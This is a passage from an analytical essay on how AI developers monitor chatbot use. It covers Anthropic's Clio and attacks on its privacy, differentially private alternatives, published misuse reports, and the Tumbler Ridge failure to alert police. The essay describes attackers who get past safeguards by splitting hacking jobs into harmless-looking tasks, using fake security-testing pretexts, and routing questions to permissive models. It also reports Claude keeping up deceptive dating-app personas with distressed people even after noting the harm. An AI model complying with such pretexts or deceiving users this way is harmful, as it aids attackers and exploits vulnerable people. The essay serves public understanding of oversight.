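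The researchers treated the concern score as the truth, although another AI model produced it. The score agreed well with human ratings on the 200 conversations they checked by hand, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, if Claude and the classifiers both overlook some kind of harm, the two measures will agree and nobody will investigate.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing mistakes that outsiders could not have found, which is part of acting in good faith. But the misses it described mostly involved explicit writing, and were much less embarrassing than a missed request for help with a weapon would have been.

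### Rare cases, and what an empty search means

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

The first is sampling. Suppose that users have 100 million conversations and Clio analyses one million of them. If someone had five conversations about an attack, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included none of them (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

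If Clio did pick up one of the five, k-means would put it in the nearest cluster, perhaps with a hundred students' questions about chemistry. The model that writes the cluster's title reads only a sample of the summaries and has instructions to describe most of them. Dropping the minimum cluster size doesn't help much, because an odd conversation usually won't get its own cluster. A high concern score might still draw attention to the conversation, but the clustering would have added little.

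For similar reasons, Clio cannot prove that misuse is absent. If a harm occurs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If Clio found no cases in one million random conversations, the rate could therefore plausibly be as high as three in a million, or 300 cases among 100 million conversations. This assumes that Clio would recognise every case it analysed, but people can hide their intentions, split a task between different companies' models or use an account that Anthropic excludes from the analysis.

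Clio can also exaggerate harm. Its instructions tell Claude to be specific about harmful behaviour and to slightly prefer titles that describe it clearly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that this can make a cluster sound worse than its typical conversation, for example by turning legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and cannot answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic therefore recommends against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. A developer that wants to publish a rate of misuse needs a separate classifier with fixed categories and some evidence of how often that classifier is wrong.

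### Wider use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published several studies using Clio. One drew on more than four million conversations to estimate which economic tasks people do with Claude, and others covered students and people seeking emotional support. Anthropic also tells people who take part in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude usage.

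*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes similar tools at other developers. OpenAI removes personal details from ChatGPT conversations, sorts them into preset categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Microsoft has summarised and clustered conversations about health with its Copilot assistant. Google has mapped how people use its Gemini models in their work. Preset categories reveal less about users than free descriptions do, because no model has to describe the users in its own words. But preset categories can only capture uses that somebody has already thought of, so they lose much of what makes Clio useful for safety.

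In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations that took place in April and May. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations in its study, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

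Anthropic kept the right to review the studies for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Otherwise, the researchers could publish what they liked, though they never saw any conversations. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, mainly where a description showed how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

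The pilot showed that mistakes are hard to catch when no one is allowed to read the conversations. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations themselves. Some questions worked there but gave misleading results on conversations with Claude, which are less casual.

The pilot also showed that research and enforcement overlap. When Anthropic finds breaches of the rules during a research run, it passes the grouped results to its safety team. Those results do not identify anyone, but the team could use them to decide where to look next.

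### Recovering private details

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio's descriptions, using a local copy they had built rather than Anthropic's own system. They added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real chats from WildChat, each invented conversation coming from a person with a known age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker then added conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the target's and make the cluster's description reveal the disease.

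When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an AI model guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone. A more cautious version made a guess in only 17% of cases but was right every time. When the researchers ran the copy on Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models, the cautious version guessed in 65% of cases and was almost always right.

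The attack gets much harder as the number of conversations grows. For an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases recovered from the Claude version fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's studies use even larger samples, so the share would probably be lower. However, the attacker's guesses about the few people affected were still all correct.

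The failure of the final audit is more worrying, because it does not depend on how practical the attack is. Across all the models, 163 descriptions revealed a disease. The AI auditor rejected none of them and gave more than half of them its top mark for privacy. Its stated reasons were that age and gender are common facts and that the medical conditions were generic. Anthropic's own test of the auditor would probably have missed this weakness. At the summary step, Claude 3 Haiku also left the disease in 49% of its summaries of the test chats, much as it might have left the asthma in Ruth's.

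One possible defence is that Clio's instructions mention names and places but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues replied that Anthropic had claimed to protect privacy in a much broader sense. They also tried conversations containing secret keys for software accounts, and recovered the key in 56% of cases.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access, but it questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argued that an attacker would not know when it was collecting the sample or what it was studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample of a huge amount of traffic, and then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues countered that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand and would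 have a motive to interfere.

For an outside audit, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. The team identified no one, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence against the simpler risk of someone identifying users just by reading the published data, but it did not test the risk from planted conversations, because the team worked from finished results and could not plant any beforehand. That risk is probably small for most users, but Anthropic has not shown this with a test.

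A smaller experiment shows why it matters that Clio paraphrases. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations and clustered them. Summaries that quoted users leaked planted text in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering for such strings stopped every leak, but cut published clusters from 54 to 32. The planted text was easy to catch because the filter included patterns written to match it.

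### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Researchers at Google have tried to provide the formal guarantee that Clio lacks. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed a similar system with differential privacy. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation. The procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

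Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε controls how much one conversation can affect the results. If ε is 1, including Ruth's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times, a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and does not depend on a model following instructions.

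Urania adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description. That model never reads a conversation or a summary of one. For Ruth's cluster, it might receive "housing", "letter" and "repairs". Her son's asthma would be very unlikely to reach the model unless "asthma" was on the list and came up in many of the other conversations.

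Urania's privacy protections remove detail from its results. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The share was 72% with the weakest privacy setting they tried and 8% with the strongest, where the number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds scored poorly, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5 when the judge marked them separately.

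Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε at 25, a very loose setting, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, the attack again worked perfectly for one of the four model families. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers and so has some stake in the comparison, but the mathematics also suggests that Urania should resist the attack better than Clio.

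Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one person. Someone who has ten conversations gets a guarantee with ε ten times as large, which may give them very little protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes combining each user's conversations and capping their total influence before adding noise.

Google has started to use these methods. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) used Urania to study the text prompts people gave Nano Banana, Google's image generator. In October 2025, Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* introduced another system, which combines differential privacy with sealed hardware. A language model answers questions about each user's data inside a protected part of the computer that even its operator cannot see into, and only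 noisy totals come out. Outsiders can inspect the processing to confirm that this is all it does. Slides from a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association, give an ε of 1 per user for the step that discovers which labels to report. Anthropic has not offered users of Clio a comparable way to check.

However, differential privacy cannot replace Clio's safety runs. It limits how much any one conversation can change the results, so the results can hardly reveal that a single conversation was dangerous. With ε at 1 and δ close to zero, a warning that would appear by chance in one run in a thousand would appear in fewer than three in a thousand when a real plotter is in the data. A differentially private system could still reveal a spam campaign with thousands of conversations. To find one dangerous person, a developer has to use a system without that guarantee, and users then have to rely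 on the developer's rules about who may look.

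## Developers' published reports on misuse

The public learns about the people these systems catch mainly from the developers' own reports, which they choose to publish. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic published three reports in 2025 and a long one in September 2026. A typical report consists of case studies that describe who the users seemed to be, what they asked the model to do, and how the company responded.

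### From a lead to a ban

An investigation starts with a lead, such as a classifier's flag, a suspicious group of conversations like the spam network that Clio found, or a tip from another company. Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people, because one account may show very little. *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (The Hacker News, June 2025) described a Russian-speaking hacker who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation. Each conversation made one small improvement to a piece of malware, so someone reviewing only one account might have seen just a programmer fixing code.

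Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what happened after a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and these researchers planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, even though its classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange.

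The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to disguise its origin and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude through other accounts without zero retention, which let Anthropic see what they were building.

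Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, then built a feature that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements.

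This is an unusually frank account of how little a ban can achieve. The same report shows why linking accounts is difficult. In another biology case, an account used to write a grant application about relatives of the smallpox virus turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning such an account cuts off all those customers, whatever each was doing.

### A hacking campaign run through Claude

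In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It spent ten days tracing the campaign, using Claude for much of the data analysis, and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

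The hackers' software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which neither a model nor a filter can easily check. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. Anthropic did not say how long the attack ran before it was detected, though that figure would have been one of the best available measures of how well its monitoring worked.

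Anthropic gave typical timings for two stages of an attack. To break in, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning the target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. To steal a database, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person spent five to 20 minutes approving what to take.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not explain what it had counted. In its own example of a break-in, humans accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time. They had a much larger share of the important decisions, because they picked the targets and approved each escalation. The attack could have been nearly autonomous, or the work of a skilled team with very fast tools, depending on which measure is used.

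Claude's hacking results were also unreliable, so the operators had to check them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the evidence that led it to blame China. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, domain names and file signatures that other defenders could use to check their own systems for the same attackers. Security firms commonly include these in reports on hacking groups.

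Some security researchers were unconvinced. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

Anthropic had already partly answered both in its account. It attributed Claude's cooperation to the cover story and the splitting of tasks, and acknowledged that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It considered it new that an AI was combining those tools with so little supervision. Anthropic also corrected its shorter public summary, which had at first described thousands of requests per second. The attack had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was serious because the estimate of Claude's share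 of the work rested partly on speed.

Later events make the central claim more plausible. The Firefox test described above showed that by June 2026 an unfiltered Anthropic model could usually produce a working attack. In September, Anthropic reported that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI had carried out or directed the attack. These events don't show that the figures for 2025 were right, and outsiders still cannot check them.

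Anthropic released more evidence in 2026, including indicators of compromise for several cases. It also noted that Microsoft had separately described a technique used in one case, in which a Russian group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to spread malware.

### Russian and Iranian propaganda

Outsiders can check propaganda campaigns more easily than hacking, because the people behind the campaigns want the public to see what they produce. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

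The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports discussed pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC News reporting, OpenAI concluded from the reports that the operators probably ran the centre themselves. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for and seemed to have produced much of its material without AI.

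The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In Peru, they posed as education officials and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish news story followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. In Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

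OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the place where it began. A campaign in the lowest category stays on one platform and shows no sign of spreading. One in the third category has reached several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5, a rating it had not given before. CNA reports in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* that the rating was based on evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly.

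The operators' reports were poor evidence of success because the operators were trying to impress their superiors. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI did confirm that the articles about the Peruvian events had appeared in the press.

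The Category 5 rating is therefore better supported than the operators' boasts, but it measures how far the story spread, so a single politician's reaction can raise it a great deal even if nobody changed their mind. It also covers the whole campaign, including parts that made little use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said that generating fake material with AI was a minority of the Russians' work.

AI probably helped the Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would accept. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the campaign's social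 media comments, which few people engaged with, Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The operators' internal reports appeared to exaggerate their results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

The gap between the two ratings fits a point made by Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, that AI made propaganda easier to produce but did not solve the main problem of getting it credibly in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranians got around this problem by borrowing the credibility of real publications.

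Reporters could check some of these findings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots from OpenAI in which Instagram's data placed a supposed American freelance writer in Iran. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on the website of Middle East Monitor, which has since removed their author pages. But only OpenAI could see what connected the bylines to ChatGPT accounts. It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or identify who was ultimately behind either campaign.

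Outside researchers have also found a mistake in one of OpenAI's ratings. In October 2024, OpenAI put a different campaign in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with UK-based websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this. The researchers could correct the mistake because the supposed partners had public websites.

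The Russian case also shows how much a developer can learn about an organisation that uses a chatbot for its paperwork. OpenAI read about pay and staffing decisions at the think tank because its managers had entered them into ChatGPT. Many ordinary managers do the same, and an investigation prompted by a false alarm could expose just as much about their staff.

### What the reports leave out

Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Choosing cases this way is sensible if the purpose is to warn other defenders, but it means nobody can use them to work out how common misuse is or whether it is rising. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but its case studies from that period describe only a few groups.

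The reports also give no estimate of how many cases the developer missed. Such an estimate would be hard to make, for the same reasons that an empty Clio search proves little, but readers can easily forget about missed cases when a company writes that it found nothing. Anthropic stressed that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it described involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is limited evidence that their safeguards work, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public had access to Fable for little more than two months of that time and never had access to Mythos 5.

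Developers may also publish a case because it is about them. In one report, OpenAI described a campaign that spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It put the campaign in Category 1, the lowest, and found that most of the posts got little or no engagement, but argued that an attack on a company in a strategically important industry should raise concerns. The campaign may well have been worth exposing, but similar posts about a smaller company would probably not have received a case study.

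Some of the published cases are embarrassing, which counts in the developers' favour because a company interested only in its image could have left them out. Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio told these people that everyone on the service was human. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude occasionally identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

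The people in these cases are spies, criminals, propagandists and users evading Anthropic's regional restrictions. None is a large, respectable customer whose loss would hurt the company. The reason could be that such customers rarely break the rules, that investigators seldom look at them, or that the company deals with them privately. Outsiders cannot tell which from the published reports.

Readers usually cannot check what a user asked the model, but they can check some other details. The report on the dating apps lists domain names, a network address and the names of the apps, so a security team can block the servers and a journalist can look for the apps. A complaint on X, quoted in The National (2026), that Anthropic kept making claims "that cannot be verified" is therefore too sweeping. But only the logs, which Anthropic holds, can show whether Claude wrote the messages, how many people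 it deceived and whether Anthropic should have noticed sooner.

### Catching rivals

The same monitoring also protects developers' business. Anthropic devoted a long part of the September 2026 report to distillation, accusing seven Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributed the largest campaign, over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. At its peak, this campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request contained the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, because a rival can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

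Anthropic looked for these campaigns much as it looks for spies. It used account data to find networks of resellers, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and tried to trace groups of accounts to a company so it could ban them together. Some users it suspects must now prove their identity or lose access.

Anthropic has a real safety argument for trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on Claude's outputs. The resulting model does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. But distillation also lets a competitor catch up at a fraction of the cost, so Anthropic would have reason to stop it even if it posed no danger. Outsiders cannot tell from the measures which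 motive matters more to Anthropic.

Through these investigations, Anthropic also saw requests from people who had never chosen to use its products. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. The requests DeepSeek forwarded included documents from an employee of a Chinese technology company that described the specifications, organisation and strategic aims of the company's flagship AI programme.

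If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek were responsible for exposing their customers, who had no way of knowing. But Anthropic's investigators learned about another technology company's AI strategy while protecting their own employer from competition. Anthropic did not name the company or explain what happened to the documents afterwards. A user who accepts monitoring to prevent attacks might not expect the developer to learn about a company's strategy from it.

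### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reason to withhold much of their evidence, because offenders adapt to what they learn about the safeguards. The biology platform's operator built an automatic test to ensure that forbidden questions went to a more permissive model instead of Claude. Anthropic also watched employees of Zhipu, one of the companies it accused of distillation, switch from Fable to models that they thought had weaker protection. A developer that explained exactly how it had linked a group's accounts would help the next group avoid the same mistake.

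Publishing the logs could also hurt other people. They may contain stolen records, working passwords or the private messages of people who were deceived on dating apps. If a developer names a company before it has repaired its systems, other hackers may attack it. Publicity can also warn suspects while the police are still investigating. In biology, the details of a request may themselves be dangerous. Anthropic sometimes deals with these risks by sharing evidence privately. It gave Apple and Google the details of how the dating apps had evaded their reviews, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

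These reasons apply much less to basic statistics. A developer could publish how many investigations it opened, how many ended without action, and how long each banned group had been active before anyone noticed. An attacker would learn little from those figures about how to avoid detection.

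## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported to the police

In February 2026, journalists revealed that OpenAI had banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had not told the police. This is the best-known case of a developer spotting a dangerous user, and it did not become public through a misuse report. Victims' families, survivors and the province are now suing the company, and a California court may have to decide whether a developer that detects a threat must act on it.

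### Confirmed, reported and alleged

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account. She then opened another one. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured.

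OpenAI has confirmed its part in these events in a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, reviewers decided that the user had broken the rules but that her case did not meet the threshold for referral to the police. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

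About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the conversations, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In thirty complaints filed in September, plaintiffs add that the investigators were overruled by the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane. They allege that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's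 chief executive, approved it. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in these decisions. In the statements Bond quoted, no one denied that some staff wanted to call the police. The remaining dispute is about who turned them down and why, which only OpenAI's internal records and the people involved can settle.

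### The threshold in June 2025

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Under that test, a user could seem quite likely to hurt someone and still not qualify for referral if nothing suggested it would happen soon. The eight months between the ban and the shooting show the weakness of that test. An attack can be a real possibility long before it is imminent, and by the time it is, the user may have switched accounts or stopped using the chatbot.

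O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if it found it today. This suggests that the outcome depended on OpenAI's threshold, not on missing information. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. She did not say whether the new criteria were in force before the shooting, or whether OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already banned.

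The conversations may also have been more specific than OpenAI's description suggests. Global News cited a report by the American magazine Mother Jones that OpenAI banned the account over talk of attacking a famous, real shopping mall. If the report is right, Van Rootselaar had named a target, though not the one she eventually attacked.

The false-alarm problem described earlier explains only part of what happened, because a company does not gather a dozen employees to discuss every flag. The automated system and the first human reviewers had done their job by identifying this account. Reviewers had presumably dismissed the great majority of cases by then, and this one still worried some of them enough to want the police involved.

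The decision is still hard to judge fairly in hindsight. If 500 accounts had caused the same level of concern that summer, reporting them all might have sent police to the homes of 499 people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them teenagers in distress or people writing fiction. If there had been only five, the case for reporting them all would have been much stronger. OpenAI could count those accounts, though it could not easily find out what happened to the people behind them.

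Banning the account was an odd compromise between these options. It enforced OpenAI's rules and stopped her from using that account, but it did nothing to protect anyone from her. It also made her harder to monitor, because she opened a new account that OpenAI did not connect with the old one. The operator of the biology platform also came back after Anthropic's ban, but Anthropic had at least told governments.

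In a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines published in full on 24 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (*OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). The letter does not resolve the lawsuits, because a company can regret a decision even if the law allowed it.

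### Whether knowledge creates a duty

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A bar customer who overhears two men planning a robbery can legally go home without telling anyone. There is an exception for people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the potential victim. Courts have long recognised such relationships between parents and young children, and between jailers and prisoners.

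The California Supreme Court added therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

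The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone to whom they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious threat. This can mean warning the potential victim or calling the police. Most American states now have some version of this duty, according to VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*. California has since narrowed its version by statute, making therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

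The campus police in *Tarasoff* also knew about the threat, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. People who compare chatbots with therapists often leave this out. Under *Tarasoff*, knowing about a danger is not enough to create a duty, so the plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI's relationship with a ChatGPT user is closer to a therapist's than to a police officer's, or find another basis for their claim.

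There is a reasonable case for extending the duty. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the principle behind *Tarasoff* is morally compelling and flexible enough to cover new relationships, including those between AI companies and their users. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a therapist, and OpenAI's staff had read what Van Rootselaar wrote. Courts have also recognized new special relationships before. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class.

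Several scholars doubt that the duty applies to chatbots under current law, TechCentral.ie reported. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that a chatbot lacks the special relationship that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University pointed out that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and bound by strict legal standards, whereas AI companies lack that expertise and professional accountability.

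If developers lack the training to assess threats, as Sharma objects, a court might hesitate to require them to do so. But they already assess threats every time they decide whether to refer a user, and the lack of professional standards could equally be a reason for legislators to impose some.

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that credible threats show up only in patterns across many sessions, so a legal duty would give developers a reason to keep and connect more of everyone's conversations. Sharma also warned that monitoring tools might flag members of minority groups more often, and that people who fear a visit from the police might stop talking to chatbots about their mental health.

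OpenAI has told the court that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In a different context, Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with a therapist. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded that this confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). Altman was describing what the law might become, so his comparison does not contradict OpenAI's legal argument. But if chats did get that confidentiality, it would be harder to explain why they should not also come with a therapist's duties.

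### Other routes to liability

A person who has no duty to help someone can take on a duty of care by starting to help. A passer-by who takes charge of an injured stranger, for example, must use reasonable care. American courts apply a similar rule to someone who takes on a service that protects third parties, such as inspecting a lift for its owner. A passenger who is hurt because the inspector was careless may be able to sue, but must usually show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the inspector had taken over a duty the owner owed to passengers, or that somebody relied on the inspection.

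OpenAI scans conversations for violence and tells the police about some users, so it has arguably taken on a protective service. The three conditions are harder to meet. People in Tumbler Ridge could hardly have relied on a review they knew nothing about, and nobody else owed them a duty to read Van Rootselaar's chats. So the plaintiffs would probably have to show that OpenAI made the danger worse than it would have been with no monitoring. That is difficult to argue if OpenAI only reviewed the chats and failed to report what it saw.

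The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if ChatGPT itself contributed to the violence. They allege that it engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies instead of steering her away from them. The special relationship matters much less to this claim, because the plaintiffs would be arguing that OpenAI's product helped create the danger. The evidence would be ChatGPT's answers, while the failure-to-report claim depends mostly on what OpenAI's employees knew.

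Either way, the plaintiffs must also prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that causation will decide negligence claims of this kind. For a call from OpenAI to the RCMP in June 2025 to have made a difference, officers would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act and do something that still had an effect eight months later. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a report and the victim still died. A referral may still be worth making, but it is hard to show what one would have achieved.

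### The penalty for looking

Suppose two developers each have a user who is planning a murder. One monitors conversations, finds 100 worrying users and reports 20 of them, but wrongly decides not to report the one planning the murder. The other does not monitor conversations. If liability depends on what a company actually knew, the first can be sued over its mistake, while the second can truthfully say it did not know. The law would then reward the company that did less to prevent the murder. Javadi and colleagues worried in 2020 that providers would "play dumb" for much the same reason.

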